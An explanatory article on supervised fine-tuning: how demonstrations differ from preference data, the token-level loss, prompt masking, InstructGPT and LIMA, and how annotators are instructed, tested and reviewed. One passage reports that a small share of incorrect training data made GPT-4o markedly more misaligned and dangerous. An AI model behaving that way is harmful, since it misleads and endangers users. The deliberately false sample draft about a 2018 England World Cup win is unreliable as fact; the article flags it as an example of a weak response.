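# Writing demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning: what makes a reference response good, and how it differs from preference data

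## What is a demonstration, and how does a model learn from it?

Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to continue text of every kind. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then uses examples to teach them to answer requests. A person or another model writes the response that the model should give to a prompt, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to that response. The prompt and response together are called a demonstration, or reference response.

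A demonstration pairs a prompt with a finished answer. If the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?", the answer might be "About six minutes for a large egg, counting from when you lower it into boiling water. Then cool it under the tap, or the yolk will keep setting." The model is trained to write that answer when given the prompt.

The same prompt can be used for preference data instead, which doesn't require anyone to write an ideal answer. A model produces two responses, such as "Six minutes, then into cold water" and "Boiling times depend on many factors, so try a few and see what suits you." A judge, again a person or a model, marks the first as better, and the record contains the prompt, both responses and the judgment. Preference data are collections of such records, sometimes with more than two responses each. The preferred response may be far from ideal,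 since it only had to be better than the other.

### Why a base model does not reliably answer

Pretraining comes before SFT. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that a base model approximates the distribution of the text in its training data.

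In such text, an answer is only one of the things that can follow a question. On a school worksheet, the next line is usually another question. Nathan Lambert's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, gives the example of a base model that is prompted with "What is the capital of France?" and continues by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes the failings of GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, partly to this training on internet text. In OpenAI's sample, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and continued with more requests of the same sort, beginning with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old."

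The base model may well know the answer, and a clever prompt can often bring it out. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the best text to put before a user's instruction to GPT-3. Two members of the team spent an hour each searching, and the team kept the best version. It improved GPT-3's responses, but raters still preferred InstructGPT, the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations and preference data, to the prompted GPT-3 71% of the time.

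### The loss, token by token

In SFT the model receives the prompt and the demonstration's response, and gives a probability to each response token in turn. The probability of the whole response is the product of these, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field. Trainers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, then flip the sign and divide by the number of tokens. The result is the SFT loss:

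loss = −(1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the response, and p is the model's probability for a token, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. The logarithm is natural. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss.

Take a very short response to the egg question, "Six minutes flat", and treat each word as one token.

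| Token | Model's probability | Loss (−log p) |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| minutes | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| flat | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| Mean | | 1.073 |

The word "flat" accounts for 72% of the total loss. The model already gave "minutes" a high probability, so it has little to learn from that word. The corrections are also larger for less likely words. A language model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Training pushes up the demonstrated token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. For the three words, 1 − p is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. An unusual phrase therefore tends to change the model more than the plain words around it, whether or not it improves the answer. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) warns that the large updates from low-probability tokens can be disruptive.

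Loss values are easier to read when converted back into probabilities. No Starch Press' *Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a sample chapter from a textbook, works through a fall from 2.3 to 1.8: the typical probability of the demonstrated token rises from about 0.1 to about 0.165. (The average in question is a geometric mean. For the egg response it is 0.34.)

During training, when the model predicts "flat", its input contains "Six minutes" from the demonstration, even if the model would have begun with "It depends" on its own. Engineers call this teacher forcing. It saves a great deal of time because the computer can process every position at once. But according to No Starch Press, the model never learns to recover from its own mistakes this way, although in use it has only its own earlier words to continue from.

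Pretraining and SFT use the same loss. They differ mainly in their data, but some settings also change. According to the RLHF Book, OLMo 2, an openly documented model, had a peak learning rate (the size of the steps) of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. The two stages also differ in which tokens count toward the loss.

### Leaving the prompt out of the sum

The loss above runs over response tokens only. Every prediction still depends on the prompt, but trainers mask it, leaving its tokens out of the sum. A user will supply the prompt, so the model doesn't need to get better at writing one.

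To tell prompt from response, trainers wrap each message in special tokens that show whether it comes from the user or the assistant, and another token marks the end of the response. This end token counts towards the loss like any other response token, which is how the model learns to stop. The RLHF Book comes with a small exercise that trains the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on No Robots, a set of human-written demonstrations. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred steps it answers concisely and stops.

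When a conversation has several turns, trainers can compute the loss on only the assistant's last message, or on all of its messages with the user's masked. Training on all of them also teaches the model to copy the assistant's early replies, including any weak ones in an otherwise good conversation.

Masking the prompt is a convention, and the evidence for it is not very strong. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) compared it with a loss that gives prompt and response tokens separate weights. With masking, the probability of prompts fell during training, while the average probability of responses hardly moved for most of the models. Training is meant to raise the probability of responses, but an average over hundreds of tokens can hide a large change in a few, and the first words of a response may decide whether the model answers or produces another question.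 The best weight on the prompt also varied, and for Mistral models it was zero, which is ordinary masking.

*Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 synthetic examples with and without the mask. The average score was 38.7 with the mask and 39.4 without it, and the gap grew to about two points with English and French excluded. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single pair of training runs. Masking seems a reasonable default, though it may slightly reduce performance in languages the model handles poorly.

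### A model that copies frequencies

The model that minimises the loss reproduces the frequencies in its data, including how often faults occur. Much of the practice of writing demonstrations depends on this property.

Say that 5% of the responses to some kind of prompt have a fault: they cite a source that does not exist. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a response of the faulty kind. The part of the average loss that depends on p is

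L(p) = −0.05 × log p − 0.95 × log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.05/p = 0.95/(1 − p), so p = 0.05, where L is 0.199. A model that committed the fault only 1% of the time would have a loss of 0.240, and one that never committed it would have an infinite loss. So if a model commits the fault less often than it appears in the data, training pushes its rate back up towards 5%.

In general, if q is the distribution of responses in the data, the expected loss equals the entropy of q, which training cannot change, plus the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the model. That divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) states the equivalence for both pretraining and SFT. In *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026) call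 the SFT objective "mode-covering" because the model must spread its probability over every kind of response in the data rather than concentrate it on the best kind.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) looked beyond demonstrations partly because likelihood training puts probability on poor examples as well as good ones. Their models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They also objected that the loss does not separate important errors from unimportant ones. An invented fact and an unusual synonym can add the same amount to the loss, because a token's loss depends only on its probability. Their results allow a rough check on how closely the models copied their data. A model that matched its data perfectly would win half of all comparisons with it, and a supervised model of roughly 13 billion parameters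 won 43% against the original summaries.

Several conditions apply to the result:

- The frequencies are those among comparable prompts. If the invented sources all occur in medical answers, and those make up a tenth of the data, the model learns a 50% habit in medicine and none elsewhere.
- Each token has to count equally across the dataset. Some software averages within each response first, which gives extra weight to the tokens of short responses and tilts the copied frequencies towards them.
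- Real training never reaches the minimum. Kalai and colleagues note that a perfect match would take a prohibitive amount of data.
- The habit appears at its trained rate only if the system draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Stiennon and colleagues always took the likeliest token, because it gave better summaries. Under that rule a 5% fault may vanish, and a 60% fault may turn up nearly every time.

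Experiments with mixed data give partial support. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained very small models on true and false answers in different proportions. When the errors were consistent with one another, the models favoured the false answer more often as it became more common, in 52.8% of test pairs when half of the training answers were false, 72.2% when 60% were, and 90.4% when 80% were. When the errors were random, the models still favoured the true answer in 59.9% of pairs, even though 90% of the training answers were false. This need not reflect a preference for truth, because random errors are spread across many different strings, and the true answer can easily be likelier than any one of them. If the same holds for large models, a fault that every writer shares will do more harm than an equal number of unrelated mistakes.

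*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers and found that even 10% incorrect data made its outputs markedly more misaligned and dangerous than the original model's. This is a harder case for the simple picture, but the derivation does not rule it out. The derivation determines only what the best-fitting model does on prompts like those in the data, not what it carries over to other prompts. The 5% rule is therefore a sound guide to how a model will respond to prompts like those in its dataset, but it does not reliably predict side effects on other prompts.

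### InstructGPT and the usual order of stages

The usual order, demonstrations first and preferences second, goes back to InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues took a method that Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries and applied it to the whole range of requests OpenAI's customers were sending to GPT-3. They used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, then worked in three steps.

The contractors first wrote demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Next, the contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, most of them from the fine-tuned models. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, higher for responses the contractors would probably prefer. In the last step, the fine-tuned model wrote responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made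 high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its behavior after SFT. This use of a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

| Step | What people supplied | Training prompts | Written by contractors | Sent by customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A response | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
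| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

There is more preference data than the numbers of prompts suggest, because a ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36.

The demonstrations were short. Responses to contractors' prompts averaged 38 tokens, with a median of 18, or perhaps a dozen words. Responses to customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens, with a median of 39. The way the team built the dataset partly explains this. Contractors often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the team made many training items from each instruction by putting different selections of the examples into the prompt. These prompts were long, averaging 437 tokens, but often needed only a brief answer. Because instructions were reused this way, the 13,000 demonstrations covered fewer than 13,000 distinct tasks.

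The team trained on the demonstrations for 16 passes. After the first pass, the loss on held-out demonstrations was getting worse, the standard sign of overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Surprisingly, further passes still improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, so the team chose its final SFT model by reward-model score. This is probably because the loss measures how well a model predicts another writer's exact words, and readers don't care whether a response matches those words. There are many good ways to explain how to boil an egg, and a model that has become too sure of one of them will do badly on the loss while still giving good advice.

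Training on demonstrations alone produced a good part of the improvement over GPT-3. Raters ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with the specially written prompt, the SFT model, and finally the models with reinforcement learning. OpenAI described the whole process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

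The steps also differ in whose text the model learns from. The contractors' responses are off-policy for GPT-3, meaning that they don't come from the model being trained. (In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever chooses the next action, here the next token.) In the last step the model learns from responses it has just produced, which are on-policy. Zhao and colleagues also count responses from a stronger model or from earlier versions of the same model as off-policy. Preference data is off-policy if it is a fixed file of old comparisons, and on-policy if it consists of fresh comparisons between the current model's responses.

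SFT is still the standard first step after pretraining in 2025 and 2026, according to Manning's *Instruction Fine-tuning*, from the published edition of Lambert's book. In the systems that Zhao and colleagues survey, preference training and reinforcement learning now follow it. The reinforcement learning often uses a score from an automatic check, such as a test that a program must pass, instead of a reward model. Some systems then use distillation, training one model on another's outputs, to transfer abilities from one stage or model to the next. The RLHF Book advises builders not to fixate on any single stage, because later training can correct for some of the noise in the demonstrations.

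## What are writers told to do, and how is their work checked?

A model trained on demonstrations reproduces their faults about as often as they occur in the data, so developers try to keep faults out through written instructions, tests for writers and reviews of their work. OpenAI described its methods for InstructGPT in 2022, and Meta described those for Llama 2, a family of chat models, in 2023.

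### What Meta and OpenAI asked for

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) summarises Meta's instructions to writers. Responses had to be informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. If a prompt could lead to a problematic response, writers had to put harmlessness before informativeness and helpfulness. Truthfulness is not part of that rule, so presumably writers could withhold information but could not state anything false. Meta also told writers, with examples, to avoid sexually explicit text and text that encourages crime, dangerous behaviour or abuse.

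Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the criteria differently, telling contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. Contractors were to work out what the user wanted as best they could, skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and still consider truth and possible harm.

In the final evaluations, the team had contractors grade the finished models on truthfulness and harmlessness first, reversing the priorities they had followed when writing. The team explained that it cared most about these two qualities, but putting them first in training would have required deciding when a model should refuse, which it left to later work.

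The InstructGPT instructions are best known for their definitions of "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless". OpenAI wrote these definitions for people grading responses in the final evaluations, not for people writing demonstrations.

A helpful response follows the user's intention. It is clear, doesn't ramble or repeat the question, and answers what the user meant to ask even if they asked it badly. It doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. It also doesn't invent context. For example, if a user wants a polite reply to an email, the reply shouldn't say the user is busy this week unless the user said so. If the instruction is too confusing, the response should ask for clarification and explain what is confusing.

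A truthful response is accurate and doesn't mislead. A summary, for instance, should contain only what is in the original text. If a question assumes something false, the response should correct it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The response should say that she didn't, rather than "It's not totally clear."

A harmless response doesn't injure people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, the environment or institutions people depend on. OpenAI's list of things to avoid includes abusive language, bad real-world advice, encouragement of crime, and sexual or violent content the user hasn't asked for.

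A writer can use all of this as a checklist, but it doesn't establish which criterion takes priority when two conflict, and OpenAI's two sets of instructions differ on this.

### Behaviour documents

Since 2024 OpenAI has also published the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. Parts of it look like very short demonstrations. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first version, pairs ideal responses with non-ideal ones in its examples. If a user asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting, the ideal response is "I can't help with that", and the non-ideal one starts listing methods.

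OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major update to the Model Spec that puts more emphasis on letting people customise the models. OpenAI ranks the parties who give instructions, whereas Meta had ranked the qualities of a response. In what OpenAI calls a chain of command, OpenAI comes first, then the developer who built a product on the model, then the user. Most of the Spec consists of defaults that developers and users can override, within limits that OpenAI sets.

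A request can override some defaults without an explicit instruction. In the April 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which implies that swearing is fine even though the default is to avoid it.

Anthropic has published a similar document, a constitution for its Claude models. Such documents are good evidence of what a company wants but weaker evidence of what its training data contains. *SpecEval* (2025) built 2,360 prompts from the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and collected responses from 16 models. Its main analysis used a model to judge whether each company's models followed that company's own guidelines, and found significant and consistent discrepancies. These show that a developer can publish a clear rule and still release a model that breaks it, but not that anyone wrote bad demonstrations,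 because the discrepancies could have arisen at any stage of training or from errors by the judge.

### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Touvron and colleagues print a demonstration for a user who wants a brutal roast, with swearing. The writer refused, saying that "intentionally hurting someone's feelings is never acceptable", and recommended positive and constructive feedback instead. This is a correct demonstration under Meta's instructions, because swearing at someone could count as abuse and harmlessness comes first.

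A contractor following OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT's training data would probably have written the roast, because those instructions put helpfulness first and the user asked for it. It might have begun, "You had to ask a bloody chatbot for abuse because nobody who has met you could be bothered." The Model Spec of April 2025 also seems to allow this. It treats a request to talk like a pirate as permission to swear, so an outright request for swearing should be enough too, unless a stricter rule on insults applies.

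OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluations are harder to apply here. Graders were normally to prefer the more harmless response, but they could choose the more helpful one if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or loan applications. A joke the user asked for seems to fit this exception, but the same instructions list abusive language as a harm, and a grader who took that literally would choose the refusal.

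Both responses can be good demonstrations, each under its own guideline, but if half the writers for the same dataset roast and half refuse, users will get one or the other by chance. A developer is probably better off with one debatable rule that every writer applies than with two sensible rules that conflict.

### How data companies set out the task

Companies that supply training data have published some of their working documents. Each describes how one company organises the work, or advises others to, but not how good the resulting data is.

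Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a guide for teams setting up a project, includes a template for collecting demonstrations for a general chatbot. The template lists six criteria: relevance, coherence, informativeness, naturalness, correctness and appropriateness. The list resembles Meta's, but it adds naturalness and reduces harmlessness mostly to a respectful tone. Under an accompanying style guide, writers should use logical structure, American spelling, a polite tone that is neither too formal nor too casual, and little humor. They may consult outside sources but must put the material in their own words.

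Reviewers grade each response with a rubric of nine components, such as factual accuracy, completeness, conciseness and formatting. Each component has three grades: major errors, minor errors and perfect. Leaving a factual error in the prompt uncorrected is a minor error for accuracy. Spelling "color" the British way is also a minor error, under a different component. As one simple rule, the guide suggests rejecting any response that has a major error, so a response that let a false premise stand without repeating it could still pass.

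The template also shows how hard it is to write good instructions. It tells writers to give detailed responses rather than short, unhelpful ones, but the rubric penalises unnecessary detail. One example of a bad response to "photosynthesis?" is "it's how plants make food from sunlight", which is informal but correct, and about the right length for a one-word question. Under the heading "Language", the good and bad examples are identical, so writers can't learn anything from them. A writer who follows the other examples may learn that longer is better. Mercor itself notes that models pick up the stylistic preferences of the people who write and rank responses.

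In the process described in *SFT*, a page of Scale AI's technical documentation, the writer instead starts with a prompt and a model's response, and can rewrite the response into an optimal one. In the sample record, a user asks how to bake a raspberry pie and the model replies that it can't help. The writer's version starts with gathering the ingredients. The record can also include a written justification and ratings of the model's response for instruction following, truthfulness, factuality and tone.

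This format makes checking easier because a reviewer can see what the writer changed and why. But it may also lead writers to keep wording from the model that is merely acceptable.

### Revising a weak draft

The criteria are easier to understand when applied to a difficult prompt. Suppose a user asks:

> Why was England's World Cup win in 2018 so controversial?

The question is ambiguous, since several sports have a World Cup, and its premise is false. France won the football tournament in 2018. A hurried writer might produce this:

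> Great question! England's victory at the 2018 World Cup is still one of the most debated moments in sport. Many fans felt that key refereeing decisions went England's way, and others thought the team had been lucky with the draw. In the end, whether the win was deserved depends on your point of view!

The draft's worst fault is untruthfulness: it accepts a win that never happened and invents refereeing decisions to explain it. OpenAI's graders would have wanted the premise corrected. Under Mercor's rubric this is a major error, because the response not only fails to correct the prompt but also adds significant false claims of its own.

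The draft also fails on helpfulness, in OpenAI's sense of answering what the user meant to ask. The user has very likely mixed up the year, since England won a famously disputed men's cricket World Cup final in 2019. The draft doesn't consider this or mention any sport.

The draft isn't informative by Meta's standard either. It doesn't mention a match, opponent or decision, and it would fit almost any tournament if the country and date were changed. The first sentence after the greeting mostly repeats the question, which OpenAI's instructions warn against, and the last sentence adds nothing. "Great question!" and the closing exclamation mark probably break Mercor's rule against too much enthusiasm. The draft is harmless and grammatical.

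A better response would be:

> France won the football World Cup in 2018, not England. You may be thinking of the men's cricket final in 2019. England and New Zealand were still level after an extra over each, so England won for hitting more boundaries. Many people thought this was a poor way to decide a final, and cricket's governing body later dropped the rule. If you meant the 1966 football final, the argument is about whether Geoff Hurst's second goal crossed the line.

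The correction comes first, so the user can't miss it. Most of the response then addresses the most likely meaning, and the last sentence covers another meaning in case the guess was wrong. The writer could have asked which sport the user meant, but OpenAI's instructions reserve such questions for requests too confusing to answer. Here a sensible guess is less trouble for the user than another round of messages. A strict reviewer might reasonably cut the sentence on 1966 for conciseness.

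Writers may not get much practice with ambiguous prompts. Contractors wrote most of InstructGPT's SFT prompts themselves, and people who invent a question usually know what they mean by it. In the data it labeled for ambiguity, OpenAI marked 5.1% of SFT prompts as ambiguous, compared with 7.9% of reward model prompts, which came mostly from customers.

### Testing the writers

Meta gave candidates four tests before they could work on its data.

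| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in all | 90% on the first section, then an average score of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two written answers | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
| 3 | 31 questions on grading responses and ranking them | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
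| 4 | Responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

In the fourth test, which is the closest to the job itself, Meta's staff read each response and judged whether it was ready for use. The second and third tests mostly measure whether a candidate shares Meta's judgments. That is sensible if the aim is a consistent dataset, but it also means the people hired would share any blind spot in Meta's team.

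OpenAI selected its InstructGPT contractors on four criteria:

- Agreement with researchers on which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings.
- Agreement with researchers on how to rank several responses to the same prompt.
- The quality of demonstrations they wrote for sensitive prompts, which researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- Their own account of the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech.

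The team used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two criteria and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the demonstrations. It set no cutoff for the last criterion, which it included because it wanted a group that could spot offensive content across many cultures but could not legally hire by demographic group. The final choice was partly subjective.

Three of these criteria concern sensitive material, but by OpenAI's tags, only 0.9% of the prompts in the SFT training set had sensitive content, compared with 6.9% of those for the reward model. The screening suited ranking better than writing. Neither company lists a test of subject knowledge or fact-checking ability. A writer with excellent grammar and good judgment about offensive language could still have written the weak draft about England.

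Limited evidence suggests that OpenAI's screening didn't produce a more uniform group of judges. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, to see whether people who had produced none of the training data liked the same models. When comparing responses, members of this group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened contractors. These figures are weaker evidence about writing, because people can agree with each other and all be wrong, and the unscreened group wrote no demonstrations.

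### Reviewing the responses

At Meta, experienced content managers read the demonstrations before any went into training. They approved a response if it was consistent with the earlier conversation, followed the instructions in the prompt, had no grammar, spelling or other writing errors, and didn't fall into any of the harmful categories. If it needed only small changes, such as corrected spelling or better structure, the reviewer could edit and approve it. If it needed major changes, the reviewer rejected it and wrote feedback on what to improve.

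Those four conditions don't include truth, although Meta had asked its writers for truthful responses. The weak draft about England would meet all four, because it has no earlier conversation to contradict, answers the question asked, is grammatical and harms nobody. Meta's reviewers may well have caught factual errors anyway, but these are harder to spot than misspellings, and a reviewer who has to look up every claim will check far fewer responses in a day.

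Even with these checks, Touvron and colleagues found that data from different annotation platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different model performance. They conclude that developers should check data even when they buy it from a vendor. They give no figures and don't name the vendors, so the cause is unclear. It could have been the skill of the writers, the prompts they chose or how each vendor explained the task.

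### Time, pay and changing instructions

The weak, vague draft takes a minute or two to write. The revision takes longer because the writer has to notice the problem with the date, check who won in 2018 and look up how the 2019 final ended. If writers earn the same for every accepted response, and reviewers look mainly at grammar and harm, the weak draft pays better by the hour. A writer in a hurry may also paste in a chatbot's answer. Pay and time limits therefore affect data quality partly through review, because rushing does less damage when reviewers check the things that take time.

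OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT contractors about the work, and 19 replied. All 19 said the instructions were clear, 17 said the pay was fair, and 6 said the task was repetitive. This isn't strong evidence of good conditions, because the survey was voluntary, fewer than half of the roughly 40 contractors answered, and they were answering the people who had hired them. The survey also didn't measure whether better-paid or less bored contractors wrote better responses.

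Instructions also change while people are working. Ouyang and colleagues amended theirs when parts were confusing or inconsistent, and answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. Mercor warns against leaving such answers in a chat, where new writers won't find them. It recommends recording questions and their outcomes in a spreadsheet. It also recommends numbering each version of the instructions and linking each response to the version its writer was following.

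Version numbers on the guidelines let reviewers judge a response by the rules in force when it was written, so writers don't lose credit for responses that were correct at the time. They are also the quickest way to find responses that a later rule change has made wrong. For example, if a developer decides in June that the model should roast people who ask for it, every May response that refused such a request becomes a fault.

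### Learning which writers to trust

A reviewer judges one response at a time. Another option is to estimate how reliable each annotator is and have the model learn less from the unreliable ones. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) does this automatically during fine-tuning, for tasks where the answer is one of a fixed set of labels, such as answering multiple-choice questions or deciding whether a comment is toxic.

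Each annotator i has a reliability βᵢ between 0 and 1. The method models the label y that this person gives to prompt x as a mixture:

P(y | x, i) = βᵢ × p(y | x) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

Here p is the language model's own probability for the label. The first term covers the case where the annotator answers as the model would, and the second covers the case where they pick a label at random. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, adjusting the model and all the reliabilities together. If every βᵢ equals 1, the loss reduces to the ordinary SFT loss over the K labels. The method requires only a record of who gave which label, without correct answers or ratings of the annotators.

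Differentiating the loss shows what the mixture does. Compared with ordinary SFT, it multiplies each label's effect on the model by

w = βᵢ p / (βᵢ p + (1 − βᵢ) / K)

Suppose an annotator chooses one of four options, and the model gives that option a probability of 5%. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.64 and the label still changes the model a good deal. If it is 0.1, w is 0.02 and the label has little effect. With the mixture, unexpected answers cause the large corrections seen in SFT mostly when they come from reliable annotators.

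Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on four collections of real crowd labels. In one, annotators judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. A mid-sized model trained in the ordinary way on one label per comment scored 84.7%. It scored 92.4% when trained with the reliability estimates, and a model trained on correct labels scored 96.3%. On the three collections whose annotators varied widely in quality, the method beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 points. It made no real difference on the fourth, which was labeled by trained raters of similar quality.

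These gains are probably larger than a typical project would get, because the researchers built each pool from the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels and left out everyone in between.

Some of the simulated results favor the new method even more. In one setting, two of the three simulated annotators answered two-option questions correctly only 10% of the time, far less often than if they had guessed, and 63% of all labels were false. The largest model then scored 26%, far below chance, after ordinary training and 76% with the new method. Careless real annotators are unlikely to be wrong so consistently.

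The method doesn't yet work for demonstrations, because a written response isn't one of K options and so there is no obvious equivalent of a random guess. Ghiasvand and colleagues leave that problem open. Their largest model had 780 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They also give each annotator a single reliability per task, although the same person may be much more reliable on some subjects, such as cookery, than on others, such as tax.

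A prompt in an SFT dataset often has only one response, so developers can't take a majority vote, and the writer's record may be the best clue to whether an unchecked response is good. To build that record, a developer can store the writer and vendor with every response and have someone check the facts in a sample from each writer and vendor. It can then drop or rewrite the work of those who do badly.

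## How many demonstrations are needed, and how good and varied must they be?

Demonstrations take a lot of time to write and check, so developers want to know how many they need. The datasets they have described differ in size by a factor of about two thousand. OpenAI used about 13,000 demonstrations for InstructGPT in 2022. In 2023, Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting them for Llama 2 at 27,540 because they had decided that tens of thousands were enough. Another team got good results that year with 1,000. Some open recipes from 2025 use about two million.

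The number needed depends mostly on what the demonstrations are for. About a thousand good ones can teach a strong base model to answer like an assistant, but scores in mathematics and programming keep rising as demonstrations are added well beyond that number.

### The LIMA experiment

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training. They wanted varied prompts but responses in a consistent style. They took 800 examples from existing collections and wrote the other 200 themselves.

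| Source | Examples | Average response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories from Reddit | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the team | 200 | 334 |

Stack Exchange is a family of question-and-answer sites. Super-Natural Instructions is an academic collection of language tasks, and the team took one example from each of 50 tasks.

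The team selected Stack Exchange examples mostly with simple rules. They took high-scoring questions from many different sites and kept the top answer only if it scored at least 10. They then dropped answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. They chose the Reddit stories by hand because popular Reddit posts are often jokes.

LIMA has 1,000 demonstrations, less than a tenth as many as InstructGPT, but they contain more response text. Multiplying the counts by the average lengths gives about 685,000 response tokens for LIMA, more than half of them from wikiHow, and about 555,000 for InstructGPT.

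For the main test, the team used 300 new prompts, 230 of its own and 70 from Reddit. Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those the team had collected from other models in April 2023, choosing the better response or calling a tie. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Anthropic's Claude's in 46%, Google's Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

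The most informative comparison is probably with Alpaca 65B, the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-generated examples. Raters tended to prefer LIMA's responses. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples can work better than fine-tuning on 52,000, but the datasets differ in so many ways that the comparison doesn't show why.

Zhou and colleagues admit that the people who wrote LIMA's training prompts had been in close contact with those who wrote the test prompts, so the two sets share some assumptions. However, this similarity doesn't seem to fully explain LIMA's results. On 20 test prompts unlike anything in the training data, the team rated 45% of responses as excellent and 20% as failures, compared with 50% and 12% in a general sample of 50 prompts. The team also found LIMA less robust than commercial models, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could produce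 a weak response.

### Variety, quality and quantity in a smaller model

To find out which features of the data mattered, the team ran ablations, experiments that each change one feature. They used a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 training examples, because training on 1,000 was less stable with a model this size. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the responses for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

The first ablation tested prompt variety by comparing Stack Exchange questions, which cover many subjects and forms, with wikiHow prompts, which are all "how to" questions. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher. The team acknowledges that the two sources may differ in other ways, and the wikiHow responses are in fact more than three times as long.

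To test quality, the team trained another model on unfiltered Stack Exchange answers. It scored 0.5 points lower. The filters had removed both low-scoring answers and answers in the wrong style, so the difference can't be attributed to quality alone.

Training on up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples had no visible effect on the score. The team concluded that adding examples helps little unless the prompts also become more varied.

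The grading scale makes that conclusion less certain. Its top grade describes a response that uses headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and none of the six grades mentions accuracy. A model could have improved at physics as the dataset grew and still received the same grades.

A much smaller addition had the clearest effect. LIMA's original demonstrations each have one prompt and one response, and in 10 test conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. The team added 30 multi-turn conversations to the data and retrained from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and only 1 turn in 46 failed. Ten conversations is a small test, but the improvement is large for 30 added examples. It suggests that a dataset needs some examples of each kind of exchange, and that a few may be enough.

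### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If that is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

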